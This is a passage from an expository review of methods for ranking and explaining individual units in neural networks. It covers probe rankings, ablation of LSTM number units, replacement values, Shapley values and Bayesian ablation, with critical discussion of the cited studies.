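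The formula can give a nonzero sensitivity to a unit whose direct contributions never affect which label the network picks. The network picks the label with the highest score, so adding the same amount to all nine scores doesn't change its choice. Suppose a unit has a readout weight of 2 to every label and an activity of 0.5 on the first words of people's names and 0 elsewhere. Its sensitivity to the label for those first words is 1, even though it directly adds the same amount to every score. Subtracting each unit's average readout weight across labels from its weights would remove this error.

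Xin and colleagues tested the rankings for four labels by setting units to zero one after another, in order of sensitivity. They computed the rankings on one set of texts and measured accuracy on another. Accuracy on the target label fell much faster than accuracy on the other labels. Overall accuracy hardly changed, as expected, since most words are not names. One unit was in the top ten for both the beginning of place names and the continuation of organisation names, and accuracy on both labels dropped when they set it to zero.

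This supports the rankings, but how strongly depends on how the ablation was done. Xin and colleagues define it as setting h_i(t) to 0, which doesn't specify whether the zero is also passed to the next time step. If the zero affects only the readout, the ablation removes exactly the contributions that the ranking measures, so some agreement is almost guaranteed. If the zero is also passed on, the ablation also tests the unit's later effects, which the ranking leaves out.

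They also trained three more networks from different random starts. The units that carried a given label differed, but some relations between labels recurred in all four networks. For example, units sensitive to the beginning of one type of name also tended to be sensitive to its continuation. The pattern of shared labels may therefore reflect something about the task.

### Rankings from probes

Without the readout weight, label sensitivity is the difference in a unit's mean activity between labels, which requires only the activities and labels. Antverg and Belinkov used such a ranking, called Probeless, which sums the absolute differences over all pairs of labels. They compared it with two rankings derived from probes. The Linear ranking, based on work by Dalvi and colleagues, orders units by the size of their weights in a linear classifier. The Gaussian ranking, introduced by Torroba Hennigen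 and colleagues in 2020, assumes that activities are normally distributed and repeatedly adds the unit that most improves a probe's performance.

Researchers had usually judged a ranking by giving its top units to the probe that produced it and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov object that this accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as the quality of the ranking. To separate the two, they ran both probes with all three rankings, with each ranking reversed, and with a random order, for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer.

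In almost half of the cases, every ranking did better than the random order and every reversed ranking did worse, as one would hope. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the order of the units. The Gaussian probe sometimes did better with a random or reversed order than the Linear probe did with its own ranking, and in other cases the Linear probe had the same advantage over the Gaussian one. With few units, the Linear probe did better with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own.

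Memorisation explains part of this. Antverg and Belinkov also gave the probes a control task that assigned each word a random label, which they could only memorise. With enough units, the Gaussian probe had a smaller gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task, so some of its accuracy came from recognising particular words rather than from the grammatical information in the units.

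Their other objection is that a model may encode information without using it. To test whether the information is used, they changed the values of the top-ranked units and checked which word the model predicted. They learned little from setting units to zero, because about 400 of the 768 units in an early layer could be zeroed without affecting the predictions, and in some cases a reversed ranking gave better results than the original. They then moved each top unit from its mean for one label towards its mean for another, with larger steps for higher-ranked units. Ideally, the model would then predict the same word with only the property changed, such as "slept" instead of "sleeps". The table gives the share of predictions in the last layer that changed in this way, with the number of units moved in brackets.

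| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking came last on all three properties, although its probe had generally been the more accurate of the two. Probeless was usually behind in the probing tests, but here it did best on two of the three properties, and it did so with fewer units.

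Probeless's lead over the Linear ranking is not very convincing, though. The intervention moves each unit in proportion to the difference between its two means, and Probeless picks the units where this difference is largest, so it tends to produce the largest total change for the same number of units. The test also moves the highest-ranked unit by eight times the difference between its means, which may take it well outside its normal range.

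Antverg and Belinkov studied transformers, so figures such as the 400 dispensable units do not apply to recurrent networks. Their objections still apply, because they concern only a vector of activities, a label and a probe, however the network computed the vector. Recurrence is another reason for caution, because a probe reads the hidden state at one step, but the network may use the information many steps later, or may have used it already without erasing it.

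### Sanity checks for explanations of units

After ranking units, researchers often describe what a unit does, such as "this unit responds to people's names", and then need a score for how well the description fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 such scores with two checks. The first takes a description that fits a unit and removes half of its labels at random, which makes the description too narrow. The second adds random labels to the original description until it has twice as many, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases.

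A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of units in both checks, on real units and on simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly. The table shows results for real units in vision and language models. The last column comes from a separate test on units whose meaning was known, such as final-layer units that each stand for a class. It measures how consistently a score ranks correct descriptions above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and chance is near 0.

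| Score | Fell after removing labels | Fell after adding labels | Known units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of the unit's active inputs that fit the description | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Precision: share of fitting inputs on which the unit is active | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Difference in mean activity | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Correlation, half of the inputs chosen for high activity | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
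| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Overlap: inputs that are active and fit, divided by those that are either | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |

Only correlation, overlap, the F1 score, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. Recall matters most in practice because people measure it when they check whether a description fits a unit's most active inputs. For a unit that responds to dogs and cats, the description "animal" gets perfect recall.

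Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a concept applies to 10 of 10,000 inputs and a unit detects it perfectly. Removing five of the ten labels lowers accuracy from 100% to 99.95%. This is a fall of 0.05 percentage points, and Oikarinen and colleagues required 0.1 for a fall to count as noticeable.

Rank correlation between a unit's activity and a label failed both checks for a similar reason. The many inputs without the concept dominate the correlation. This problem does not arise when Spearman's ρ is used to compare two rankings of units, because that comparison involves no rare labels.

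The formulas that the tests use to evaluate descriptions can also rank units. Probeless uses the difference in mean activity for a property with two values, and label sensitivity multiplies this difference by a readout weight. Suppose a text of 1,000 words contains 50 names of people and 100 other names. Unit A has a value of 1 on the 50 names of people, unit B has a value of 1 on all 150 names, and both are 0 elsewhere. For the label "person", the difference in means is 1 for A and 0.89 for B, so B would rank first if its values were 20% larger. The correlation with the label is 1 for A and 0.55 for B, regardless of the scale of their values. A unit that ranks high by mean difference may therefore respond to something much broader than the label.

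Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a reliable score must pass both checks, but that passing them does not guarantee reliability. A description that fits a unit's strongest responses may also miss most of what the unit does to the output. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) removed each channel of an image classifier in turn and measured the effect on every image. The 0.2% of images that activated a channel most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% for 31%. Strongly activating images mattered more than average ones, but were too few to account for most of the effect. The classifier was not recurrent, and the early pictures of LSTM cells for quotation or line length came without comparable figures.

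### Explaining a network that reads brain signals

Oliva, Changoluisa and colleagues (2026) combine several of these scores in *Explainability of Recurrent Neural Networks for Enhancing P300-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The P300 is a rise in scalp voltage about 300 milliseconds after a person sees an image they are waiting for. A computer can use it to identify which of several flashing images the person is attending to. The researchers used recordings made with 32 electrodes from eight people, and trained simple tanh networks of 50 units to read one second of signal in 32 steps.

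They first computed, for each hidden unit and time step, the difference in mean activity between signals that followed the target image and signals that followed another image. In the network they show, the difference was largest at the last step but also rose between 250 and 375 milliseconds and between 500 and 688 milliseconds. Since the network based its decision on the last step alone, they suspected that it was losing useful information from earlier steps.

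They therefore added a layer that combines the outputs of all 32 steps. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on target and non-target signals, rose from 0.71 to 0.80. Unlike most visualisations, this view of the hidden activity led to a hypothesis about the network and a redesign that performed better.

Oliva and colleagues then used the weights of the new layer to explain the timing. With a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, the large weights of one network were at about 375 to 500 and 750 to 900 milliseconds. The earlier period fits the P300. Oliva and colleagues offer two explanations for the later one, and the weights fit both. One is late visual processing in the brain. The other is an overlap in the data. The next image appears after 400 milliseconds, so its own P300 would arrive at 700 milliseconds or later, and the network may use it as evidence that the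 current image was not the target.

One study ranked electrodes by summing the absolute input weights from each electrode to all 50 units. This score leaves out everything after the input weights, including whether the units affect the output. The study also multiplied each input value by the gradient of the predicted probability, which takes the path to the output into account. For one person, both scores ranked two forehead electrodes highly, but blinks also produce large signals there. For another, the input weights ranked electrodes at the back of the head highly.

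Oliva and colleagues take the agreement with neuroscience as support for these explanations. But in the studies they cite, the P300 is strongest at the front, middle or back of the head, depending on the study, so many different electrode maps would have agreed with some of them.

The study's main comparison is between networks trained separately with and without the added layer. It shows that access to earlier steps helps, but not that the network needs the steps with large weights in particular. Oliva and colleagues did not remove a hidden unit, an electrode or a time step from a trained network to see whether the predictions got worse. They suggest that their results could allow cheaper devices with fewer electrodes. A simple first test of this would be to replace the signals of the low-ranked electrodes with their means and measure accuracy again.

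## Removing one unit at a time

Ablation ranks units by how much accuracy falls when each is removed on its own. It requires running the whole test set once per unit, and each score depends on the test sentences and on the value that replaces the unit's activity.

Lakretz and colleagues ranked the 1,300 units of an LSTM language model by setting each one to zero in turn. Chien and colleagues later measured timescales in the same network, which gives a second ranking of the same units to compare with the first.

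### Two units out of 1,300

The test was subject-verb agreement. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to agree with "boys", not with the nearer noun, "car". The network processes the sentence up to the verb and is correct if it gives "greet" a higher probability than "greets". Lakretz and colleagues built seven sentence types of increasing difficulty from short word lists, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They also used a mixed set of sentences from real text that Linzen and colleagues had introduced in 2016.

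Units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, were the only ones whose removal consistently brought accuracy down to around chance (50%) when a noun that differed from the subject in number came between subject and verb. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the conditions, and a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Sentence | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
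| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
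| Sentences from real text | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. Both help even when no noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb, as the rows with "openly and deliberately" show.

Some of these results are only loosely "around chance". Without unit 776, accuracy was 63.7% on one sentence type and 39.9% on another, "the boys near Pat greet", where the intact network reached only 68.9%. With 600 sentences, the sampling error near 50% is about 2 points, so neither figure is at chance. In the second case, the network ranked the wrong verb form above the right one in most sentences.

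### How the gates store number

Lakretz and colleagues averaged the gate values over many sentences and found that both units largely behave as a number-storing cell should. Between subject and verb, the input gate is shut and the forget gate is near 1, except that the input gate stays slightly open for one word after the subject. They speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "school buses", where the second noun carries the number.

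Unit 988 stores a negative value in its cell after a singular subject, and unit 776 does the same after a plural one. Unit 988's readout weights to singular verbs are negative, so its negative value raises the scores of those verbs. Its weights to plural verbs form a separate group.

The gates also need a signal that the verb has not yet come. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that might supply it by training a linear probe to predict how many phrases are still open at each word. A few units had unusually large weights in the probe. The activity of one of them, unit 1150, consistently rises from the subject to the main verb and drops straight afterwards, even when a clause with its own verb comes between the two.

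This "syntax unit" has exceptionally strong connections to the two number units. Its weights to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below it. While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which keeps the stored number in place. When it turns negative after the verb, it pushes the gates the other way, so the cells can store the number of a new subject.

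Lakretz and colleagues give no figure for removing unit 1150 alone, but doing so cannot have brought accuracy to around chance across the hard conditions, because only units 776 and 988 had that effect. Unit 1150 might be expected to rank near the top, since ablation includes effects through other units, but perhaps other units supply enough of the same signal. The evidence for its role therefore comes mainly from its activity and its weights.

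The number units also act on each other. When unit 776 is active, its negative value pushes the input and forget gates of unit 988 towards 0. In "the boys near the car greet", this should help stop unit 988 from storing "car" as a singular subject. Removing unit 776 takes away the plural signal and may also let in a false singular signal. The fall from 92.0% to 48.0% could include both effects, so it doesn't measure only what unit 776 adds to the verb scores.

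### Why short sentences survived

Removing a single unit never lowered accuracy by 10% or more on the easiest sentences, in which the verb follows the subject directly or after one or two adverbs. The network must therefore have another source of number information for these sentences. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from the activities of all units except 776 and 988 at the subject. They then applied the classifier to the activities at later words in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets".

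They scored the classifier by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that it gives a random plural sentence a higher score than a random singular one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a classifier that is always wrong. It stayed fairly high up to the second "the" and then fell to 0 around the second noun, so by then the activities encoded the number of the second noun instead of the subject's. "The boy greets" has no second noun before the verb, so this short-range memory is enough.

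Lakretz and colleagues identified ten short-range units in the second layer. Their readout weights separate singular from plural verbs, as those of units 776 and 988 do, so they feed number information directly to the output. Removing any one of them did little harm, and only removing all ten clearly reduced accuracy on the easy sentences. For these sentences, a score near zero for one unit is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use it.

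### The same network ranked by timescale

The context swap measures how long a change in earlier words continues to affect a unit's activity. By this measure, Chien and colleagues found that both number units had timescales of about 3 words and ranked 129th among the 635 usable units of the second layer. The syntax unit had a timescale of about 7 words and ranked 64th.

These ranks are imprecise because the timescales are whole numbers, so many units tie. Roughly 190 units have timescales of 3 words or more. If 129th is the first rank among units with a timescale of 3 words, about 60 units are tied there, and the two number units could rank anywhere from 129th to about 190th.

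The timescale ranking gives some information about these units. All three known units are in the slowest third, while a random unit would rank 318th on average. But a researcher who examined only the 60 slowest units would have missed all three, including the two that matter most for long-distance agreement. Timescale also ranks the syntax unit ahead of the number units, whereas ablation ranks it behind them.

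Chien and colleagues write in their abstract that the method gave long timescales to units known to track long-range grammar. This fits the syntax unit well, but in the body of the paper they call the number units' timescales medium. A number unit does not need to be among the slowest, because it has to hold its value only until the verb and should then be reset.

Ranking units by their number of strong weights to the input and forget gates of their layer would give yet another order, with unit 1150 first. Most of the units that receive strong weights from unit 1150 have medium or long timescales. A researcher looking for units that control memory would do better with this ranking than with single ablations.

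### Twenty Italian networks

Lakretz and colleagues write in a footnote to the English study that the key findings recurred with other random starts and settings, but they give no figures. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) reports the detailed replication, which used Italian networks. The researchers studied a published network and 19 more that they trained on the same text with the same settings but different random starts. They again zeroed each network's 1,300 units one at a time.

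In the published network, unit 815 had the largest effect. Removing it lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% for a plural subject followed by a singular noun, and from 98% to 95% in the reverse case. The study also reports these effects as z-scores, or standard deviations from the average of all 1,300 removals. The 19-point loss has a z-score of −27.1, and the 3-point loss has one of −30.1. Most removals barely change accuracy in the reverse case, so the standard deviation there is about a tenth of a point and even a small loss produces an extreme z-score. An extreme z-score therefore shows that a unit is unusual, but the network may not depend on it heavily.

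All 20 networks had at least one unit with a significant effect in each condition. However, removing a single unit never reduced any network's accuracy to chance, so the English network's heavy reliance on one unit for each grammatical number is not typical. Lakretz and colleagues then removed the top-ranked units together. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, accuracy fell to chance after an average of two units were removed, and after fewer than four in every network. With further removals, accuracy fell to about 10% because the networks chose the singular verb almost every time.

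They also tested gender agreement. In "il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" ("the boy near the mother is pretty"), the adjective must be masculine to agree with "bambino". Removing three units left average accuracy at 56% for masculine subjects followed by a feminine noun and 52% for feminine subjects followed by a masculine noun. There was no comparable default to one gender.

The network predicts a singular verb by default, so it needs to store the subject's number only when the subject is plural. This is why removing the units hurt performance more on plural subjects. If the test had contained only singular subjects, the same units would have ranked as nearly useless.

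In 19 of the 20 networks, the top unit opened and shut its gates in much the same way as the English number units. The coding differed, though, and seven of these networks used a single unit for both numbers, with a positive value for one and a negative value for the other, as unit 815 does. Units with this function recur from one training run to the next, although their position in the layer is arbitrary.

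Lakretz and colleagues also compared the ablation ranking with each top unit's direct contribution, which they calculated by multiplying the unit's readout weights by its mean activity just before the verb. In the published network, only the top four units strongly separated singular from plural verbs, and only those four had a significant effect for plural subjects when removed alone. Averaged over all 20 networks, the contribution fell steadily down the ablation ranking. The two methods agree well here, but the comparison covers only the top ten units by ablation, so it cannot show how many units contribute a lot but have little effect when removed.

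The ranking also led to a prediction that can be tested without ablation. If one or two units hold the number of a distant subject, the network should fail when it has to hold two such numbers at once. An example is "the sons that the girl near the fathers loves avoid", where "loves" goes with "girl" and "avoid" with "sons". When the two subjects differed in number, the network did better than chance on the outer verb but worse than chance on the inner verb, mostly giving it the number of the outer subject. In the same test, 61 Italian speakers also made more errors on the inner verb but stayed slightly above chance. The network's failure is good evidence for the account of its number units because it occurred with no units removed.

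### A network that repeats words

The same pattern of a few influential units appears in word repetition, a very different task. Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, trained an LSTM encoder to read a word as a sequence of speech sounds and an LSTM decoder to reproduce it. The decoder receives information about the word only through the encoder's final hidden state. The trained network correctly repeated all 30,000 English words in its training set and 97.25% of 400 invented words.

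Dager and colleagues then zeroed the recurrent units one at a time and tested each damaged network on 800 real and 400 invented words. Most of the damaged networks made errors on fewer than 20% of the words. Removing an encoder unit generally did more harm than removing a decoder unit, which they suggest is because the encoder has smaller and less redundant circuits. Units 49 and 31 stood out, and removing unit 49 raised the error rate to about 80%.

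The kinds of error were more informative than the error rates. Without unit 49, the network usually began a word correctly but stopped too early, so that "fishing" came out as "fish" and "framework" lost its last sound. Longer words were affected most. Without unit 31, the network tended to replace sounds or put them in the wrong order, often by swapping vowels. A ranking by error rate would place these units first and second without showing that removing them causes quite different failures.

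Dager and colleagues trained ten more copies from different random starts. In each copy, only 2 to 4 units had an effect of more than 20% when removed, almost all of them in the encoder. The most damaging removal always made the network stop too early, as with unit 49. These results are stronger evidence than a high rank in one network, because both the small number of influential units and the function of the top one recurred.

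Dager and colleagues also looked for two routes that psychologists have proposed for human speech, one for known words and one for new ones. If the network had such routes, removing some units might mainly damage real words, while removing others might mainly damage invented words. Instead, every removal damaged invented words about as much as real words or somewhat more. They caution that this does not rule out two routes, since each route could, for example, be spread over so many units that removing one would barely affect it.

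### The replacement value

All three studies set the unit's activity to zero, which removes the unit's information but also affects the rest of the network through the zero itself. Without unit 49, for example, the decoder may have stopped early because it lacked information about the word's length, or because a zero from that unit signals the end of the word. Repeating the ablation with the unit's mean activity in place of zero would help distinguish these explanations.

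The choice can even reverse the apparent role of a unit. Suppose a unit like 988 outputs −0.8 after a singular subject and 0 after a plural one, and its readout weights add −2 times this output to the singular verb's lead over the plural verb. The rest of the network adds −0.7 to this lead, which slightly favors the plural. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the unit's mean output is −0.4.

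| | Lead after a singular subject | Lead after a plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.9 (correct) | −0.7 (correct) |
| Unit fixed at 0 | −0.7 (wrong) | −0.7 (correct) |
| Unit fixed at its mean | 0.1 (correct) | 0.1 (wrong) |

The unit distinguishes singular subjects from plural ones. It seems to serve singular subjects under zero ablation and plural subjects under mean ablation because each method sets it to a constant that makes the network treat all subjects alike. The names "singular unit" and "plural unit" therefore depend partly on the choice of zero, although the gates and readout weights provide independent evidence for them. If a unit stores the two grammatical numbers as 0.8 and −0.8, the mean is also 0 and the two methods agree.

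Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama systematically compared replacement values in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024). They describe the damage from ablation as the loss of the neuron's information plus the "noise" from a value unlike those the rest of the model normally receives. Besides zero and the mean, they tried replacing the neuron's activation with its most common value, which they call peak ablation, and with values recorded while the model processed random or generated input.

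One test removed a random half of the neurons in the attention layers of the language model Mistral 7B. Accuracy at predicting the next word or word piece fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. Replacing the neurons' values with values from other inputs lowered it to between 18% and 27%. In an image model, zero, mean and peak ablation were about equally good. Most of the neurons had values centred on zero, so the three constants were often close together.

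These models are transformers, and Pochinkov and colleagues removed neurons in bulk, so their results don't show how a ranking of single recurrent units would change. The noise could matter more in a recurrent network, because the constant enters the other units' gates at every step. A simple precaution is to rank the units twice, once using zero as the constant and once using the mean.

### When removal has no measured effect

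Removing unit 988 had no substantial effect on accuracy over the mixed set of real sentences, although it lowered accuracy by 33 points on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets". An average over many kinds of sentence easily hides such a loss. If a quarter of the set had been sentences like this one and the rest unaffected, overall accuracy would have fallen by about 8 points, less than the 10% that Lakretz and colleagues required for an entry in their table. They conclude that carefully built test sentences are necessary to understand the network.

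Constructed sentences have the opposite weakness, because they come from a few templates and a short list of words. A test can miss a unit that matters for questions or long lists if its templates include neither, so it helps to check whether different sentences select the same units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) makes this check in seven large language models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, it measures how consistently separate parts of the data select the same top 1% of units, and how far accuracy drops without them. The drop varied between models, so selecting units consistently does not guarantee a similar effect in each one.

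Accuracy can also miss a real effect. If the correct verb's share of the two verb forms' total probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the answer still counts as correct. In the Italian study, Lakretz and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis of the published network with this share as the score. They found two significant units for singular subjects and four for plural ones, the same numbers as with accuracy. Accuracy was enough to find the strongest units here, but the two measures may still differ on smaller effects.

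## Removing groups of units, and units at chosen moments

Ablating one unit measures what the network loses while all its other units still work. Redundant units can therefore all score near zero, as the ten short-range number units did.

Suppose units A and B store the same bit, and the output is correct as long as either one is intact. Removing either unit alone has no effect, so each scores zero, but deleting both because of those scores would destroy the output.

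### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in the early 1950s, deals with this by testing each unit in combination with every possible set of other units. Let v(S) be the network's performance when only the units in the set S are intact. In a network of n units, the value of unit i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of units in S.

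The formula is equivalent to removing all the units and restoring them one at a time. The Shapley value of unit i is the rise in performance when that unit is restored, averaged over all possible orders. With A and B, whichever unit is restored first brings back the output, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

Suppose the bit must also pass through a relay unit R to reach the output. The output is then correct only if R and at least one of A and B are intact. When the units are added one at a time, R is the unit that makes the output correct in four of the six possible orders, and A and B each do so in one. The values are therefore 2/3 for R and 1/6 each for A and B. Single ablation would give 1 for R and 0 for both A and B.

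Interchangeable units get equal Shapley values, and a unit that makes no difference in any combination gets zero. The values add up to the performance of the intact network minus its performance with all units removed. In the earlier example of four cells that each add 1 against a rival score of 2.5, each of the four gets 1/4 and the idle fifth cell gets 0, so the Shapley value distinguishes the contributing cells from the idle one, which single ablation could not do.

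Units with low Shapley values can still be unsafe to remove as a group. If ten units store the same bit, each gets only 1/10 and may rank below a unit that adds 0.15 by itself, although removing all ten would do far more damage than removing that one. The Shapley value also depends heavily on comparisons in badly damaged networks. A unit is equally likely to take any position in a random order, so about half of the comparisons are made with more than half of the units missing. Zero ablation may add much more noise in those comparisons than when only one unit is missing.

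The number of possible sets of intact units doubles with each added unit, from about a million for 20 units to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64. Researchers therefore sample random orders instead of testing every set. With 1,000 orders, the value of unit A in the three-unit example has a standard error of about 0.012, so sampling cannot reliably rank units whose values differ by less than that. For a network of 1,300 units, 1,000 orders require 1.3 million runs of the test set, compared with 1,300 for single ablation.

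Treating groups of units as the players reduces the computation needed. *Characterizing dynamic functional connectivity subnetwork contributions in narrative classification with Shapley values* uses seven brain subnetworks as the players. These have only 128 combinations, so the Shapley values can be computed exactly. The researcher has to choose the groups beforehand, and the values don't show how much each unit within a group contributes.

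### A game-playing network with a paradoxical lesion

*Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) concluded that even simple neuronal systems must be analyzed with multiple lesions. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which estimates Shapley values from such lesions. The paper demonstrated the method on a model from neurophysiology and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of a brain. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (Keinan and colleagues) then applied it to neurocontrollers, small networks that control an artificial agent.

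A later study shows in detail how the two kinds of ranking can disagree. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a 19-neuron network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. One of its output neurons, neuron 0, connects to itself, which makes the network recurrent.

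Removing neuron 0 hardly changed the score. But when Fakhar and Hilgetag cut single connections instead, the most important one in the network was neuron 0's connection to itself. Cutting it therefore did more harm than removing the neuron with all 11 of its connections, including this one.

Neuron 0 stands for "no action", and input neuron −4 drives it strongly. Its inhibitory self-connection keeps it from overriding the other actions. Without that self-connection, the agent mostly stands still and loses. If the connection from −4 is also cut, neuron 0's activity stays low and the agent plays normally again. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, because a second lesion repairs the damage from the first.

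In a simplified version, performance is 0 when the input connection is intact and the self-connection is cut, and 1 in the other three cases. The Shapley values are then +1/2 for the self-connection and −1/2 for the input connection. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same signs in the full network, whereas single ablation gave the input connection almost no importance.

It is harder to explain why their analysis also ranked neuron 0 first among the neurons. Removing the neuron removes both the self-connection and the input connection, which is harmless in the simplified version, so the neuron as a whole should score about zero. Its high score must come from combinations in which other neurons are missing too, where the network is furthest from normal operation. The analysis of the connections is therefore more convincing than the ranking of the neurons.

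Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single removal changed the correlations between the activities of all neurons. Removals that changed these correlations more tended to lower the score more, but the changes in correlations were unrelated to the Shapley values. Two measures based on single removals can therefore agree while both miss the same interaction.

To find interactions directly, they took the Shapley value of a pair treated as one element and subtracted the value of each member when the other is absent. A negative result means the pair is redundant, and a positive result means it contributes more together than its members do separately. The result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for A and B without the relay, and 0 − 0 − (−1) = +1 for the self-connection and the input connection. Single ablation gives zero for A, B and the input connection, but the interaction term shows that the reasons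 for these zeros differ.

### A nearly silent unit with a large contribution

A Shapley value can also be computed for each moment of the output. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) did this in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* for an echo state network, a recurrent network with random recurrent weights in which only the readout is trained. The network had 36 tanh units, and its task was to continue a chaotic time series.

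Unit 32 was almost silent, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet it contributed considerably to the output. Across the 36 units, the correlation between activity and contribution ranged from positive to negative. The unit with the largest readout weight varied little in activity but a lot in contribution, and the unit with the smallest weight did the opposite. This pattern recurred with 50 different random starts. A ranking by amplitude would have put unit 32 near the bottom, which is an actual case of the mismatch that the examples with two linear units showed to be possible.

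Shapley values add up to the network's output by definition. Fakhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the method divided the output correctly, but the direct contributions C_i h_i(t) also add up to the output, apart from the input's own term, and divide it differently. Checking the sum can therefore reveal arithmetic errors, but not which division is more useful.

A large contribution late in the run can also be misleading. The network feeds its own output back to its units, so a removal changes every later step. If a lesioned network still produces the right kind of oscillation but drifts out of phase, the missing unit's measured contribution is large at every later step, even though the network may still do most of its task.

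### Bayesian ablation

One can also ask which combinations of units work and how often they include a given unit, instead of averaging the unit's effect over all combinations. In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe each combination by a mask, a list of zeros and ones in which 0 means that a unit is set to zero. If the network has accuracy p with a certain mask, they give the mask the weight p / (1 − p), the odds of a correct answer. They then divide each weight by the sum of all weights to get a probability for each mask.

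The importance of a unit follows from the probability q that it is intact in a mask drawn from this distribution:

importance = 1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. An irrelevant unit is intact in half of the draws, so H is 1 and its importance is 0. An essential unit is nearly always intact, and a unit that ruins performance is nearly always absent. Both have an importance near 1, so one has to look at q to tell them apart.

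The table compares three scores for the relay network above, plus a fourth unit that does nothing. The scores are based on an assumed accuracy of 95% when the bit reaches the output and 50% when it does not.

| Unit | Accuracy lost in single ablation | Shapley value | Bayesian importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay R | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| A and B, each | 0 | 0.075 | 0.06 |
| Idle unit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

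Both methods detect A and B, but the Bayesian score puts them further below the relay. This wider gap depends on using odds as weights. With plain accuracy as the weight, the relay's importance would be only 0.05. Nam and colleagues chose odds because plain accuracy gives good masks barely more weight than bad ones, and because the results with odds agreed better with other measures of the network.

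The method was tested on a feed-forward network, not a recurrent one. The network receives an animal and one of 36 types of feature, such as its category, and predicts which features of that type the animal has. Masking was applied to a layer of 24 units that represents the requested type. Importance correlated with activity at r = 0.661, but many active units had low importance.

Part of this correlation is built into the test. The units take values between 0 and 1, so setting a nearly inactive unit to zero changes almost nothing, and such a unit is unlikely to get a high importance score. Active units with low importance are more informative, because removing them changes the layer's values a good deal.

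The network was also a fairly easy case because most of its units acted nearly independently. Dependencies between units reduced the entropy of the whole mask by only 4.62% compared with treating the units separately. Nothing like the pair of connections at neuron 0 seems to have mattered much, so the test does not show how well the method would rank units in a recurrent network with strong interactions.

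Computing all masks of the 24 units for the 36 feature types took nearly 100 hours on a graphics processor. A second network that learned to generate good masks took about 1% of that time and came close to the exact distribution, with small but statistically significant errors. A recurrent network would need this kind of approximation, because it has to process whole sequences for each mask and usually has many more than 24 units.

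### Silencing units by response type

Groups can also be chosen by how their units respond. In *Linear and categorical coding units in the mouse gustatory cortex*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in the taste area of the brain while mice tasted mixtures of sugar and salt. After a delay of about three seconds, the mice licked one of two spouts to report which ingredient predominated. For each of 23 recording sessions, the researchers trained a recurrent network to make the same choices. About 17% of its units also had to reproduce the activity of the recorded neurons, and the rest had no such constraint.

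They then sorted the networks' 3,681 units by their average activity for each mixture, in time bins of 200 milliseconds:

- linear units, whose activity rises or falls steadily with the share of sugar;
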